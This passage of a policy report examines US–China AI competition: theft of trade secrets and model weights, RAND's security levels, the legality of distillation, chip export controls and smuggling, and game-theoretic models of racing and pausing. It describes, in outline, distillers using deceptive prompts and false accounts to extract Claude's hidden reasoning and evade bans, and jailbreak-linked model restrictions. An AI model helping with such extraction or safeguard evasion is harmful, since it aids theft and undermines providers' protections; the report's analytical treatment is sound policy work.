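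In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law against foreigners who take part in, support or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The executive branch did not have to prove in court that the firms had used Google's files. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes Ding as convicted of espionage, although the judge had acquitted him of that charge two months earlier.

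The case shows that one employee could copy valuable secrets for about a year and keep them until he left. It does little to explain why DeepSeek or Moonshot is close to the frontier, because neither company featured in the charges and no public evidence connects Ding's files to any leading Chinese model.

American laboratories also accuse one another of stealing secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain secrets. OpenAI denied this. A judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described misconduct by departing employees but had not shown that OpenAI encouraged it or used the secrets.

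### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. RAND counted one or arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Someone posted Meta's first Llama model online in March 2023, when Meta was giving it only to approved researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. RAND doesn't attribute either leak to a government.

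*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of security at AI companies, describes some smaller breaches. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the model's limited release began. Gaining use of a model is a much less serious breach than obtaining a copy of its weights.

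The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A company that does notice may stay silent to protect its reputation or an investigation, and a government may classify what it knows. The public learned of the 2023 breach at OpenAI more than a year later, from the New York Times. Stealing a frontier model's weights is easier to detect than stealing a document, though, because the weights fill terabytes.

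Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek probably didn't have the weights of the Claude models they were querying in the summer of 2026, because they went to great trouble to recover Claude's hidden reasoning through its API. A company with the weights could have generated as much of that reasoning as it liked on its own chips. A Chinese intelligence agency could still hold weights that it doesn't share.

#### RAND's five security levels

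RAND's 2024 report, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, defines five levels of protection by the attackers that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations |
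| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

SL4 should stop the top states' lower-priority operations, while SL5 should also stop those they give the highest priority. RAND assumes that these states can run more than a hundred of the lower-priority operations a year, but only a handful at the highest priority. Each level includes the protections of those below it and is less convenient. At SL5, the weights would be kept on a completely isolated network except when in use, and security would take priority over keeping the service running.

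RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the highest security level, and that doing so would probably take government help. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements.

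Laboratories say little about where they stand on this scale. *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says their position is "not publicly stated anywhere" and gives an estimate instead. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted protections against most attackers, but it excluded sophisticated state programmes that target it specifically. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that protecting weights is a standard part of the safety policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. These policies describe what the companies intend to do, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have done it.

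If SL3 is about right, a determined Chinese intelligence agency could probably steal an American model. A policy that assumes it can't would be unwise.

Know-how is even harder to protect, because it is spread across documents, messages and people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend above all that companies divide it up so that few employees know a complete method. They think protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such measures would slow companies' own research, which would also reduce their lead.

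### Is distillation theft in law?

American officials often call illicit distillation theft. The law is less clear, and little of it was written with AI models in mind. Four kinds of legal claim are plausible.

**Breach of contract** is the most straightforward claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and anyone who opens an account accepts them. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, could argue that it never agreed to the terms. Courts may also refuse to enforce a contract that creates something like a private copyright. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected its users' public posts, partly for this reason.

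**Trade-secret law** protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An ordinary answer from Claude hardly qualifies, since Anthropic sells such answers to the public, and federal law expressly permits reverse engineering. Two arguments could still support a claim. First, a federal appeals court held in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) that using a bot to collect huge numbers of insurance quotes could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Second, the reasoning traces that providers hide look much more like secrets than the answers do, and using deceptive prompts to extract them could count as obtaining them by improper means.

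The law behind the sanctions in the Ding case covers trade secrets, so the government could use it against distillers only if what they took qualifies as a trade secret. The bill that a House committee advanced in April would avoid that problem by authorising sanctions for extracting models.

**Computer-fraud law** punishes access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people don't violate the provision at issue by misusing information they are entitled to see. A customer who only breaks Anthropic's terms on distillation may therefore not be liable under this law. A company that returns through thousands of false accounts after Anthropic has banned it has a weaker defence. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company violated the law by continuing to collect data after Facebook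 had told it to stop and blocked it. Using false identities and payment details might also support an ordinary fraud charge.

**Copyright** helps providers least. American law requires a human author, and the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that material generated entirely by AI isn't protected. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also assign the customer any rights that exist in an answer, so the provider probably owns no copyright in the text that a distiller trains on.

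Even a strong legal claim is of limited use against a company with no assets in the United States. Alibaba is more exposed than most. Uren quotes Anthropic reminding lawmakers that Alibaba is listed in New York, has operations in the United States and answers to American regulators.

Using false accounts to get around a ban is probably unlawful, and recovering hidden reasoning may well be too. Training on answers that someone else obtained legitimately is much harder to challenge legally. The word "theft" describes taking secrets more accurately than it describes the training.

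### The charge of hypocrisy

American laboratories trained their models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking the authors. They defend this as learning from text rather than copying it. Critics ask why a Chinese company should not be allowed to learn from Claude's text in the same way.

The laboratories can reply that how someone gets the text matters. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but had no right to build a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic's settlement with authors concerned the pirated copies. By the same reasoning, training on a model's answers could be acceptable even if obtaining them through false accounts is not. They can add that distillers agreed to terms that forbid distillation, while people who buy books make no such promise.

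This reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic's own pirated library fails the test set by the reply. Many websites also prohibit automated collection in their terms, and Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company ignored Reddit's terms and kept collecting posts after saying it had stopped. The laboratories sometimes object that distillers use their work to build a direct competitor, but many authors and news publishers make the same complaint about chatbots.

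The charge is strongest against a laboratory that asks for sympathy or compensation. It is much weaker against a government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities from a rival, because that aim doesn't depend on whether Anthropic treated authors fairly. A government could, without contradicting itself, restrict distillation and make American laboratories pay for the books they use.

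## Choosing export controls that fit the evidence

American companies have few legal remedies against a Chinese company that distills their models or steals their secrets, so the US government relies mainly on export controls. It has restricted advanced chips and chipmaking tools since October 2022, and large-scale chip rentals to Chinese companies since November 2026. It has restricted finished AI models only once, for 18 days in June 2026.

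### From the first chip controls to the H200

The October 2022 controls have two parts, according to a later notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. One restricts advanced AI chips and their use in supercomputers. The other restricts chipmaking equipment, so it is harder for China to replace the chips it can't buy.

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, designed weaker versions that it could still sell to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these, the H800, which the United States banned from sale to China in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

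The broadest rule came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended its chip controls and added a control on the weights of some closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, gives the threshold for the weight control as 10²⁶ training operations. Training Kimi K3 probably took about a tenth as many operations.

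The control on weights would have done little to prevent copying, since distillation doesn't require the weights and thieves would ignore the licence requirement. It also never took effect. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that BIS told its officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the rule, two days before it was to apply. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

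President Trump loosened the chip controls further in December 2025. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security had normally refused such licences, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review in January. Among other conditions, China may receive at most half as many chips of a given type as American customers do, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

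Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy. But a single developer with all of them could pretrain a model of K3's size in about nine days.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in a foreign data centre. Grunewald writes that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), BIS confirmed in May that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy the chips. They could still rent them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS began to map these rentals after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

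The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China with "significant" computing power. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H200 working with 8-bit numbers, that is

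1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

so the threshold equals about 758 H200s.

On 758 chips, pretraining K3 would take about 16 months, while fine-tuning it on ten billion tokens of Claude's answers would take about eight hours. The rule could therefore prevent large training runs abroad, but it would hardly affect the use of distilled data.

BIS counts linked data centres together, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a training run between them, but separate small sites could still serve users. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that firm's research, reports that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. A further gap is that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, according to the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

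The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end the service. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models.

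Enforcement may be difficult because the Commerce Department seems not to have wanted the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, former State Department official Chris McGuire takes this to mean that Commerce resisted publication "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also accused Commerce of standing in the way.

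An administration can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would control remote use by statute, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill was still pending on 4 December, according to Nanos and colleagues.

### Smuggled chips

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

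Grunewald also describes larger allegations. Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive say she helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. In a separate case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of power, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred megawatts. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

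Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At the prices and power needs in Grunewald's cases, that would be up to about a million chips, more than 20 times the number of licensed H200s. The public evidence for the estimate comes from trade statistics, in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

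A mismatch of this kind doesn't prove smuggling. Taiwan records where it first ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are better evidence, because shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones. But the 1.5-gigawatt total relies on private data that outsiders can't check.

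Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that is roughly right, export controls have left large gaps, and China's recent progress doesn't show what its developers could do under controls that worked.

Nvidia has begun to tighten its own checks under pressure from Congress. On 30 November, it announced that cloud companies renting out its chips would have to verify users' identity and location, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Such checks could catch a Chinese company renting under a false name, but they would do less about servers already running in China, whose owners have no reason to cooperate.

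### The June controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's own non-American staff (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

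The government was concerned about jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), not distillation. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Uren thinks a ban like this would probably have stopped distillation, but only because it stopped nearly everyone from using the models. It also covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so distillers could still use older ones.

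A narrower ban would require companies to know who their customers are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation and advises AI developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, it could have kept serving Americans, but Chinese companies using false identities might also have kept their access.

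### Two readings of Chinese progress

Many people see strong Chinese models as proof that chip controls fail, because Chinese engineers can do more with fewer chips. Anthropic argues that the controls do hold China back and that Washington should tighten them. It says much of China's progress comes from copying other models through distillation, which makes the controls' effect harder to see. Neither Nvidia, which makes money from looser controls, nor Anthropic, which gains from tighter ones, is a neutral judge.

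The two readings lead to different predictions:

| | If chip controls fail | If Anthropic is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chinese developers get enough chips, or need far fewer | Chinese developers stay short of chips | A large gap that has changed little, despite smuggling and renting |
| Lag | It keeps shrinking | It stays short only while Chinese developers can use American models | It shrank until early 2025 and has fluctuated since |
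| After losing American models | Little changes | Progress slows sharply | Nobody has tried it; small experiments suggest a modest delay |
| After losing rented and smuggled chips | Little changes | Progress slows | The November rule is the first serious test |

#### Compute

The evidence on compute suggests that export controls have not failed altogether. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies has stayed about the same, and that this is why the gap in model ability has held steady. If Chinese developers no longer needed the best chips, they would also have little reason to rent them through intermediaries or risk buying smuggled ones.

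Export controls are only one cause of the compute gap. American companies also have far more to spend. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency figure of over $400 billion in capital spending by five large technology companies in 2025, with a further 75% increase expected this year. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have more chips than they do now, but probably still fewer than their American rivals.

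#### Lag

Most of China's catching up happened between September 2023 and January 2025, when chip controls were already in force, but the early rules were a weak test of what strict ones would do. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules.

Since then the lag has gone up and down without a clear trend, which neither reading predicts very well. Some Chinese developers don't think they are still gaining. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, as saying early this year that the gap "is actually widening".

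A rough calculation shows what lag the compute gap alone would produce. RAND's researchers cite a finding that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Suppose that leading developers also double their training compute every six months, close to the pace of the past decade. Effective compute, which counts both chips and methods, then doubles every

1 / (1/8 + 1/6) ≈ 3.4 months.

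If a follower always has *k* times less effective compute, its lag is

3.4 × log₂ *k* months.

With a tenfold compute gap, the follower should trail by 11 months. If distillation cuts the compute it needs to a third, the effective gap is 3.3-fold and the lag should be six months. If it needs only a fifth, the lag should be about three and a half months. The measured lag for public models is three to seven months, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold.

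The agreement is partly luck, since every input is uncertain. Published methods, hired researchers or a greater focus on a few training runs could produce the same saving. Still, the calculation suggests both readings are partly right. Chinese developers get more from their chips than their budgets suggest, but the shortage of chips still limits them.

#### After a cut-off

Anthropic's interpretation is weakest on what would happen if Chinese companies lost access to Claude. In the calculation, losing the entire saving would add five to eight months to the lag. But the companies could probably use open-weight models as teachers instead of Claude for many tasks, so the real delay should be shorter.

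We can learn little about the effect of distillation from the loss of Fable in June, because Opus remained available. To test it properly, every leading American company would have to shut out distillers for many months while Chinese companies kept the same chips.

Anthropic also argues that chip controls limit distillation itself. The controls probably do little to limit the collection of answers, since Anthropic's own servers generate them, or fine-tuning on those answers. They are more likely to limit the reinforcement learning that follows, which takes far more compute.

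### Chinese chips and the self-reliance argument

Critics warn that export controls will create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the restrictions may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and others customers to pay for their next designs and programmers to write software for their chips, which subsidies never could. Most Chinese developers will buy Nvidia's chips if they can, and Huawei then has trouble attracting either group. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has used a similar argument to lobby for sales to China, saying that American companies competing abroad help push back against Chinese rivals.

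The argument holds only if a lack of customers is holding Chinese chipmakers back. If Huawei can already sell every AI chip it can make, banning Nvidia sales to China won't quickly increase Huawei's output, because its main limits are factories and equipment, which the United States also restricts. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips. Selling Nvidia chips to China while blocking chipmaking tools would hurt Huawei more than blocking both, but it would also immediately give Chinese developers more compute.

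Allowing some chip sales may no longer do much to discourage Chinese self-reliance. The United States stopped H20 sales and resumed them within three months, then approved the more powerful H200 before the end of the year. A Chinese company that depends on Nvidia has to expect another reversal, so it has good reason to support a domestic supplier even while sales are legal, and Beijing has the same reason to fund one.

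Epoch AI expects little narrowing of the gap over the next two to three years, partly because China will struggle to expand chip production quickly. It thinks China's chances of catching up in chips improve further into the future. The choice of export controls therefore depends heavily on which years matter most. A stronger Huawei in 2035 should worry someone who expects a long contest more than someone who expects the decisive advances in AI by 2029, or who wants time for safety work before then.

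### Comparing the options

The delays below are rough estimates based on the calculation above and the published distillation experiments. They apply to Chinese developers as a group, and a particular company could be delayed much longer.

| Option | What it limits | Likely delay | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Compute for all purposes | 3 to 4 months for each halving of Chinese compute | Lost sales and a protected market for Huawei | Smuggling, domestic chips |
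| Controls on remote use of chips | Compute rented abroad | The same, for the rented share | Lost cloud business, friction with countries such as Malaysia | Small separate sites, data centres in the United States |
| Limits on model access, with identity checks | Distillation | Weeks to a few months | Less privacy and more trouble for ordinary customers | False identities, resellers, bought transcripts |
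| Sanctions on named companies | Distillation and theft, through deterrence | Little directly | Chinese retaliation | Affiliates, companies with little American business |
| Limits on American open weights | Learning from open releases | Close to none | More users for Chinese models | Stronger Chinese open models |
| Holding back new models | Distillation of the newest skills | At most the length of the wait | Lost revenue and later public benefits | Theft, releases by other companies |

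Chip controls probably slow Chinese developers most, though they don't close any of the copying channels. If Grunewald is right that almost half of China's compute comes from smuggled and rented chips, losing all of those chips would eventually add about three months to the lag. The effect would build gradually, because chips already smuggled in would keep working and China would keep making its own. It would be larger if American companies kept expanding their compute while China's stayed the same. Better enforcement of existing chip rules therefore looks more valuable than new rules about distillation.

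#### Checking who uses a model

Identity checks could make distillation slower and more expensive, but Uren describes a market that already gets around them. Suppliers sell foreign phone numbers and forged documents to Chinese customers, and when a check requires a live person, agents travel to poor countries and recruit someone to complete it. Students and programmers pay for much of this trade, so it would survive even if every AI company stopped buying. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers direct attacks fairly easy to stop but calls purchases of other people's conversations "an elusive vector".

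Requiring a passport from every customer would be a large burden for a few months' delay at most. A provider could instead check the identity of only those customers who use its newest model very heavily or seek its most dangerous capabilities, since checks are most useful where the stakes are highest. Distillers could respond by spreading their requests across more accounts, but the same data would then cost them more.

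In April, the White House made modest commitments on distillation. It promised to share information with American companies, help them develop good defensive practices, and "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. Uren mocked the last promise because it committed the government only to considering action. Sharing information takes few resources, though, and is worth doing because a distiller banned by one company may turn to another company's model.

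#### Punishing particular companies

In June the administration nearly went further. Uren cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist of companies that can't receive certain American goods without a licence. The department dropped the plan to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

Putting DeepSeek on an export-control list would have had little direct effect on its models, because it already couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips. Alibaba, which Anthropic wants lawmakers to penalise, has more to lose. But punishing Alibaba would also hurt American investors. A court or agency would also need better public evidence than the totals Anthropic has released.

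The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted in April for a bill on distillation sanctions. The bill would still need approval by both chambers and the president's signature to become law. Even then, the president would decide whether to impose sanctions, and fear of Chinese retaliation would still be a reason not to.

Companies can also escape a blacklist through subsidiaries. In 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended restrictions to many listed companies' affiliates, then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension was part of a truce in which China put off new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need.

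That truce makes Beijing's September threat of countermeasures credible. China's commerce ministry said it would respond if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, but it didn't specify how. If China cut off rare earths in response to a distillation penalty, the harm to American industry could easily exceed the benefit of delaying a Chinese model by a few weeks. Blocking more chip smuggling carries less of this risk, since the United States can do much of it by enforcing existing rules.

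#### Open weights and delayed releases

Restricting American open-weight models would hardly slow China, whose own open models are stronger. Chow reports that Washington is also debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home. Such a restriction would reduce American dependence on them, but Chinese developers would keep their models and chips. American start-ups that build on Kimi or Qwen would be hurt most.

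A company can protect its newest model from distillation by not releasing it, or by offering it only to customers it has vetted. Chinese developers would then have to learn from older models. But an American company relies on sales to pay for its next round of chips. And if it holds its model back while an American rival releases an equally good one, distillers can use the rival's instead.

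## Calculating whether one side can afford to slow down

An American company loses sales if it holds a model back, but it could lose its lead if it stops training. Critics of a pause say China would carry on. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this reply and argues that a pause can serve a country's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

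Whether the United States can safely slow down depends on what each country would do if it knew the other's choice, and on how far China would advance while the United States paused.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

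*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, shows that the same race can be either game. Suppose that building superintelligence first and keeping control of it is worth W, and that losing control ruins everyone at a cost of D. The chance of losing control is p. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. A country that builds while its rival pauses can expect

(1 − p)W − pD.

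Building alone beats a mutual pause only if this is above zero, which means p is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

In the table, W = 1, D = 9, and losing to the rival is worth −1. If both countries build, each has an even chance of being first. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| United States | China | Payoffs if p is 5% | Payoffs if p is 20% |
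|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Builds | Pauses | 0.50, −1.40 | −1.00, −2.60 |
| Pauses | Builds | −1.40, 0.50 | −2.60, −1.00 |
| Builds | Builds | −0.45, −0.45 | −1.80, −1.80 |

At a 5% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma because a country gains 0.50 by building when its rival pauses. If the risk is 20%, the country would lose 1.00 by building in that situation, which makes the game a stag hunt.

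The worse it would be to lose to the rival, the more a country must trust the rival before pausing, though which game they are playing doesn't change. In the 20% column, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. If losing is five times as bad, at −5, that threshold rises to 71%. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory can therefore agree that both countries would be better off pausing and still refuse to pause first.

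A stag hunt makes an agreement possible, but pausing alone still isn't sensible, because in both columns a country that expects its rival to build does better by building too.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, get a similar result for a milder choice, between normal development and a faster kind that neglects safety. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.) The first country to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Let x be the chance that a careful country still comes first against an accelerating one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

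(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 30%, a country gains 1.6 from accelerating, before subtracting c for the danger. Both countries will therefore accelerate unless c is greater than 1.6.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge leaving out second-mover advantage, the benefit a follower gets from the leader's efforts. Copying is one such benefit and would raise B. If B were 8, accelerating would gain only 0.4, and a much smaller danger would make mutual caution stable. But this assumes that coming second by a few months is nearly as good as coming first, which people who expect the winner to dominate the world don't accept.

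The report also considers a version in which the countries choose again in every period until one of them succeeds. Each country can then develop carefully while threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It also requires that each country can see what the other is doing.

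### Why a small lead is dangerous

In the models so far, each country chooses between just two options. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team decide how careful to be:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. It picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
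4. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

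s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 40%. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. For two teams that are bitter enemies, with μ set to 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. The scale is arbitrary, so these figures aren't forecasts for real companies.

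In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one side's score is higher by d, it wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With d = 0.2, the stronger side wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. Higher values of m usually make a race more dangerous, because cutting a little safety then buys a much better chance of winning.

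Adding luck also changes the result about information. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut more corners. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, sharing information raises the risk only when m is above 6.

Secrecy can also cause a race that the facts don't justify. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four.

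The American lead over China looks small on public tests, so these models suggest that both sides will be tempted to cut corners. But they assume that a follower who is close can also win. Chinese developers who got close by copying may find it much harder to overtake the leader. If so, the lead is safer than it looks, and American companies could be more cautious with less risk of losing it.

### When the leader should pause alone

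Roussel and colleagues use their model to find out when a country should pause even if its rival keeps racing. They assume that a country that wins by racing causes a disaster 15% of the time, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses takes every precaution and progresses more slowly, but it can still win.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with fairly low uncertainty (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in their notation). The last two columns show how bad a disaster has to be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

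| Leader's chance if both race | Leader's chance if only it pauses | Leader pauses alone above | Follower joins a pause above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 40% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 67% | 1.0 | 3.7 |

A leader with a 90% chance of winning should pause alone once a disaster is about as bad as winning is good. If the two sides are level, a disaster has to be almost nine times as bad as winning is good before either should pause alone. In the bottom row, when that ratio is between 1.0 and 3.7, it makes sense for the leader to pause and the follower to race, because taking risks is the follower's only real chance of winning.

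*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of technology races, likewise finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. So the case for a unilateral pause depends heavily on whether Chinese developers could overtake American ones, which a lag in months doesn't measure.

### A six-month pause with copying

The models above treat each country's ability as its own. The calculation below adds copying. It is this reference's own illustration, and uses round numbers:

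- The leader is three months ahead.
- The follower moves at normal speed while the leader has released something better for it to learn from.
- Once the follower has passed the best released model, it moves at a fraction f of normal speed.

If the leader stops training for six months, the follower catches up after three. In the remaining three months, the follower makes 3f months of progress, so it ends up ahead by 0.6 months if f is 0.2 and by 2.7 months if f is 0.9.

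Now suppose the leader keeps training but releases nothing. It makes six months of progress, while the follower makes 3 + 3f. The lead becomes

3 + 6 − (3 + 3f) = 6 − 3f months.

| Leader's choice for six months | Result if f is 0.2 | Result if f is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
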